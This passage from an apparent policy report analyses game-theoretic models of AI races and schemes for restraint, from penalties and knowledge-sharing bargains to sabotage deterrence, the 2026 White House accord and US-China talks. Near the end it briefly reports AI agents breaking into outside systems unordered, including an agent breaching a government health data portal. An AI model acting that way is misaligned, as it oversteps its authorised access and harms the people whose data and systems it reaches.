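| Low | −85.86 to −85.10 | 1.47 to 1.48°C |
| Medium | −85.57 to −85.25 | 1.47°C |
| High | −88.53 to −85.71 | 1.47 to 1.48°C |

Promises without penalties left the countries worse off than equal effort would have. With a low penalty, they did better than under equal effort, even though they broke 5 to 15 of their 69 commitments. With a medium penalty, they broke none and accepted an average mitigation level of up to 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a high penalty, they avoided ambitious commitments, and the average level they accepted was at most 0.32.

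Moll-Elsborg and colleagues conclude that strong enforcement can discourage participation, but warming peaked at about the same level under all three penalties. The high penalty made the outcome more expensive in some runs, though with only three runs for each penalty, the difference in cost could be partly due to chance.

The penalty in this simulation is automatic, so no country has to decide to impose it or lose anything by doing so. Barrett doubts that loyal countries would carry out a threat that also hurt them. A simulation in which the four countries had to decide whether to punish a cheat, at some loss to themselves, would test that doubt directly.

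## What could change the outcome for AI developers and states?

Learning agents cooperated in some of the experiments, but only under conditions their designers had chosen. No laboratory or government learns the way these agents do, by playing a game thousands of times and adjusting its behaviour slightly each time. The comparison is therefore an analogy, useful for asking which conditions made restraint worthwhile for the agents and whether those conditions hold for companies and states.

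### Do the conditions for learned cooperation hold?

| Condition | Companies | States |
|---|---|---|
| They meet repeatedly | Holds | Holds |
| Each sees what the other does | Holds for products, fails for internal work | Holds for large facilities, mostly fails for research |
| The rival adapts | Holds | Doubtful |
| Responses are fast | Weeks to months | Months to years |
| No win or disaster is final | Unknown | Unknown |

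Repetition is the easiest condition to meet. Leading companies release new models every few months. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May, September and November 2026, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) says a fourth meeting is expected in December. But SHAPER needed trials of 1,000 episodes to learn how to influence other players, while companies and governments have only one AI race to learn from. They can partly make up for this by considering how a rival would respond before they act.

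Most of the agents saw every move. LOLA agents cooperated less in the Coin Game when they had to infer their opponent's policy from its moves. AI companies have a harder task because they see each other's products but not the training and internal use that come before release.

Restraint also has to change what the rival does. OpenAI agreed to let in outside evaluators within days of Anthropic doing so, so companies do respond to each other, at least when doing so barely slows them down. It is less clear that the US government would respond to Chinese restraint. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and getting no clear answer.

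Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues that Americans keep finding new reasons to fear losing. When Chinese models trail in tests, Americans point to China's electricity supply or its engineers. She counters that electricity cannot replace the advanced chips China lacks, and that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. If the United States would race whatever China did, China would gain as little from restraint as an agent whose partner ignores its moves. Qian's account of American attitudes rests partly on a few conversations, so it gives reason to doubt that the United States would respond to Chinese restraint but does not prove that it wouldn't.

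A government is also less unified than a learning agent. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent played down differences with the Commerce Secretary over chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

The sooner the race might end, the faster a response has to be. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, permanent retaliation deters cheating if there is at least an even chance that the game is still going when the retaliation starts. If there is a 5 percent chance each month that a victory or a disaster ends the game, retaliation can start up to 13 months after the cheating does. At 10 percent a month, it has to start within about six months, and at 20 percent, within three.

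A company can change its plans in weeks, but governments usually need longer to detect a violation and agree on a response. Nobody knows the monthly chance, or whether any lead in AI would be final. Most of the learning agents never faced this problem, because a crash in their games of Chicken lost them points and then the next round began.

The number of players also matters. In the games that Souly and colleagues studied, the benefit of having one far-sighted player had already faded in groups of five, and six companies signed the White House accord described below.

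### What does transparency change?

Inspection can be enough to sustain cooperation in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma, parties caught cheating must also be punished. If inspectors catch only one cheat in four, the fine has to be four times as large as if they caught every cheat. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, it has to exceed 8 points instead of 2.

The main objection is that knowing more about a rival can make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues found this in their model, whereas Fudenberg and Koh found that visible progress makes pacing easier.

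The models differ in what the parties can do once they know each other's capabilities. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once, so a team that learns it is behind can respond only by taking fewer precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can slow down together. Revealing capabilities is therefore riskier when the parties cannot respond to each other's restraint. Inspectors could reduce this risk by reporting on precautions without revealing who is ahead.

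### When do penalties help, and when do they harm?

*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models an AI race in a population of teams that tend to copy the highest-earning strategies. Unsafe teams develop AI faster but risk a setback that wipes out their own gains. Fernández Domingos and Han later ran a version of this race with human participants.

Suppose the prize is so large that nothing else matters, and unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast. Two unsafe teams then reach prizes 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, but lose some of them to setbacks. They do better than two safe teams if

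1.5 × (1 − risk) > 1,

which means a risk below 33 percent.

A safe team loses the prize when it meets an unsafe one, so the risk must be higher than this for safety to spread without help. If half the teams are safe and half are unsafe, a safe team wins a quarter of the prizes on average. An unsafe team earns 0.75 × 1.5 × (1 − risk), which is less than a quarter only if the risk is above 78 percent.

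Penalties can therefore help when the risk is between 33 and 78 percent, because the teams would do better if they all acted safely but do not choose safety on their own. Above 78 percent, penalties are mostly unnecessary. Below 33 percent, they do harm because they slow down teams that were better off taking the risk.

This case against regulation depends on who bears the losses. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, object that Han and colleagues let a kind of natural selection remove unsafe developers, whereas real failures also affect others. Suppose the risk of a setback is 20 percent. Unsafe teams then earn 20 percent more than safe ones, so a penalty looks harmful. But if each setback also causes outsiders losses worth more than two thirds of the prize, those losses outweigh the unsafe teams' extra earnings, and a penalty that makes the teams safe does more good than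 harm.

*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*, a 2021 paper by Han and colleagues, compares penalties with rewards for safe teams. Rewards can speed up safe development, and in several of the cases studied, they avoid the harm that penalties do when the risk is low. But someone has to pay for the rewards, and it is not obvious who would in a race between states.

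Han and colleagues then combined freedom with punishment in *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-regulation in AI Development* (2022). Teams may choose whether to promise to be safe, and only those that break a promise are penalized. In a short race, this produced good outcomes at every level of risk. A government could apply this scheme to companies by making their promises enforceable in court. No court can compel states, so they would have to punish each other, and Barrett doubts that they would.

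All three papers also assume that teams copy success fairly reliably. When Fernández Domingos and Han fitted a similar model to human choices, it matched them only if copying was almost random. Penalties might therefore change behaviour less sharply than the models predict.

### Could a leader share knowledge instead of racing?

In a working paper they label preliminary, Stafford and Trager look for a bargain that two states would keep without outside enforcement. The laggard stops pursuing the most dangerous technology, and in return the leader shares some of its other discoveries. Both can then learn as quickly as before with less duplicated work, and the laggard avoids repeating the leader's mistakes.

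The precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear energy, partly through the International Atomic Energy Agency. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager think civilian assistance helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to go without them, although they acknowledge that alliances also mattered.

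A leader could instead pay the laggard to stop. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once it is too far ahead for the laggard to catch up. The laggard can foresee this and will refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep paying.

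When winning is worth a great deal, a bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small. A leader that is far ahead has little reason to share anything, and a laggard that is almost level presumably has too much to give up. But if small, near-term advances bring little benefit, the leader can persuade the laggard not to compete, as long as the laggard is far enough behind.

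A larger lead lets the leader pause for longer without losing it, but in Stafford and Trager's model it can also remove the leader's reason to make a deal. This second effect complicates the common argument that a longer American lead would make it easier to slow down. Amodei, for example, wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible so that they have room to slow down.

Sharing knowledge may help the laggard build what it promised not to build. Critics have raised the same objection to civilian nuclear assistance, and the problem looks worse for AI because the same chips and research methods serve both harmless and dangerous systems. The leader might also cheat. Stafford and Trager find that bargains can survive imperfect monitoring, and they suggest that a leader often has to forgo selling products based on a discovery to keep it hidden. But an AI company can profit from a hidden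 model without selling it, by using it to speed up research.

Rivals could also share the gains from winning. In the example from Tan's model, a state would rather lead than follow once the prize exceeds 10. That threshold rises to 20 if the follower gets a quarter of the prize, and to 50 if it gets 40 percent. One proposal of this kind, the windfall clause, would commit AI companies in advance to sharing extremely large profits. But a state that has won may see no reason to share, and in the extreme models nobody is left who could force it to.

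### Could developers pay for the risk they create?

The five factories polluted too much because they did not pay for the harm to their neighbors. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) applies this idea to Tan's model without requiring a government to impose a tax. A "matchmaker" helps companies find partners with whom to share computing power, data and some technical discoveries. It charges them a fee equal to the harm the resulting speed-up is likely to do, and spends the money on safety research.

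Suppose two companies are worth 100 each and would gain 10 between them by cooperating. If their values normally grow by 10 percent a year, the deal gives each company a boost worth half a year's progress, and Kapelko's formula adds the two boosts together to get one year. If another year of safety research would have raised the chance of a safe system by 4 percentage points, and a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, the fee is 4. The companies still gain 6 after the fee, so they make the deal.

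Companies that have met through the matchmaker might arrange their next deal privately. Kapelko expects the threat of exclusion from future deals to prevent this, since a company with few possible partners has much to lose.

Kapelko proves that Tan's suicide region disappears in a finite time if the fund pays for research that improves safety without improving capabilities. The required safety level depends on the follower's share of the prize. With a deployment cost of 8 and a catastrophic loss of 100, systems have to be 84 percent likely to work if the follower gets 40 percent of the prize, and 99 percent likely if it gets 10 percent. If the follower gets nothing, the region never completely disappears.

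Kapelko acknowledges that the scheme can fail if the safety research also makes AI more capable, and that more deals would not then fix it. A more basic problem is that the fee applies to cooperation and not to racing. In the example, if a catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000, the fee would be 40, and the companies would turn down a deal worth 10. That is the right result for that deal, but the fund would get nothing, and both companies could go on racing alone for free. The factories' charge worked because they paid for every unit they emitted. (Sharing resources between leading AI companies could also raise the antitrust problems that Felstead describes.)

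### Would the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that if one state tried to gain control of the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, through anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Each state can foresee this, so none has much to gain by trying. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and suggest that states make it more stable by agreeing on which projects would provoke a response.

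A threat of sabotage lowers the expected payoff from breaking away only if it is credible. Suppose two states are pacing and get 3 each. If one breaks away and wins, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the other sabotages the project, there is a 10 percent chance of a war worth −10 to each; otherwise, both return to racing and get 1. Sabotage is then worth −0.1 on average, slightly less than the 0 from losing the race, so the threat is not credible.

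If losing is worth −5 instead, a state will carry out its threat even if the risk of war is as high as 54 percent. But its fear of losing may also lead it to sabotage a rival that is keeping the agreement. With a 10 percent risk of war, it would choose sabotage once it thought there was a 39 percent chance that the rival had broken the agreement. Better inspection would make such mistakes rarer. Sabotage is therefore a poor substitute for verification, because it works safely only if each side already has a good idea of what the other is doing.

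A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues, much as Tan does, that the fear of a shared catastrophe does not deter a race if the first state to build AGI wins everything. Sabotage, which Hendrycks and colleagues propose as a deterrent, would more directly hurt a state that broke away, so the objection applies to their proposal only if a state expects to win before anyone can stop it. A state might expect this if its project were small or its software improved suddenly, because rivals would have little to see and few facilities to attack.

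### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's preferred name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

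The accord has four layers. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, including whether the models break into computer systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of the board receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies have no common auditor and no single testing method, although they are to meet regularly to develop standards.

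At a meeting on 3 December, the companies and the administration agreed on deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of the year, and minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have their board committees meet by 31 January.

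The auditors could catch problems that a company misses or would rather ignore. But they report to the company's own board, so rivals learn little about whether they can safely slow down. The accord also sets no limit on speed and no penalty for breaking a promise. Penalties made promises work in Han and colleagues' model and in the climate simulation by Moll-Elsborg and colleagues. Bad publicity may mildly penalize a company that ignores the accord, but only if outsiders find out.

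An earlier measure, an order Trump signed in June, has the same weakness. It lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reported that participation was voluntary and that Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he feared a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead. Advocacy groups then complained in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the framework for these reviews was confidential. A review can delay a model's release, but the company can still use the model internally and train its successor in the meantime.

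The government's new Super Intelligence Force also told AI companies in October to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that the same body must keep the United States ahead, so it may have to choose between safety and that lead if an incident calls for a slowdown.

### What have the United States and China agreed?

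After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, their governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the Chinese one keeps the term AI.

An incident channel can prevent a mistake from looking like an attack. Cooperation enforced by permanent retaliation is especially fragile because a single false alarm ends it. If each round brings a 2 percent chance of a false alarm, cooperation has only a 36 percent chance of surviving 50 rounds. AI agents could cause such alarms, since they have already broken into outside systems without anyone ordering them to. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

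The governments have said little about how the channel will work. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to share. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. The US request for incident reports is a start on the first step.

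On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology. This would be a modest version of Stafford and Trager's bargain. Sharing these methods could make both sides safer without greatly reducing the leader's advantage, but neither side gives up any technology in return. Bessent warned in the same speech that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

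Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA reports that none of the written statements released after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account includes keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding that people should make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

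TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be difficult, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is technically involved. The understanding may still hold without inspection if each side fears its own systems' errors enough to keep people in charge anyway. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries, which gives both sides a reason to remove the delay of human approval.

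The American and Chinese governments are both still trying to win the AI race. The White House said in its 2025 AI Action Plan that America was "in a race to achieve global dominance" (Wilson Center, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, 2026). Bessent said the "biggest risk" for the United States on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" AI. China's stated aim is to lead the world in AI by 2030.

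Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy with a licence is the H200, but Bessent said China had ordered few of them because it was trying to develop its own. The restrictions slow China down without its consent, so they do not require trust. But they give China a reason to stop relying on American suppliers. If it succeeds, the United States will have less to offer in exchange for restraint and less to withhold if China breaks an agreement.
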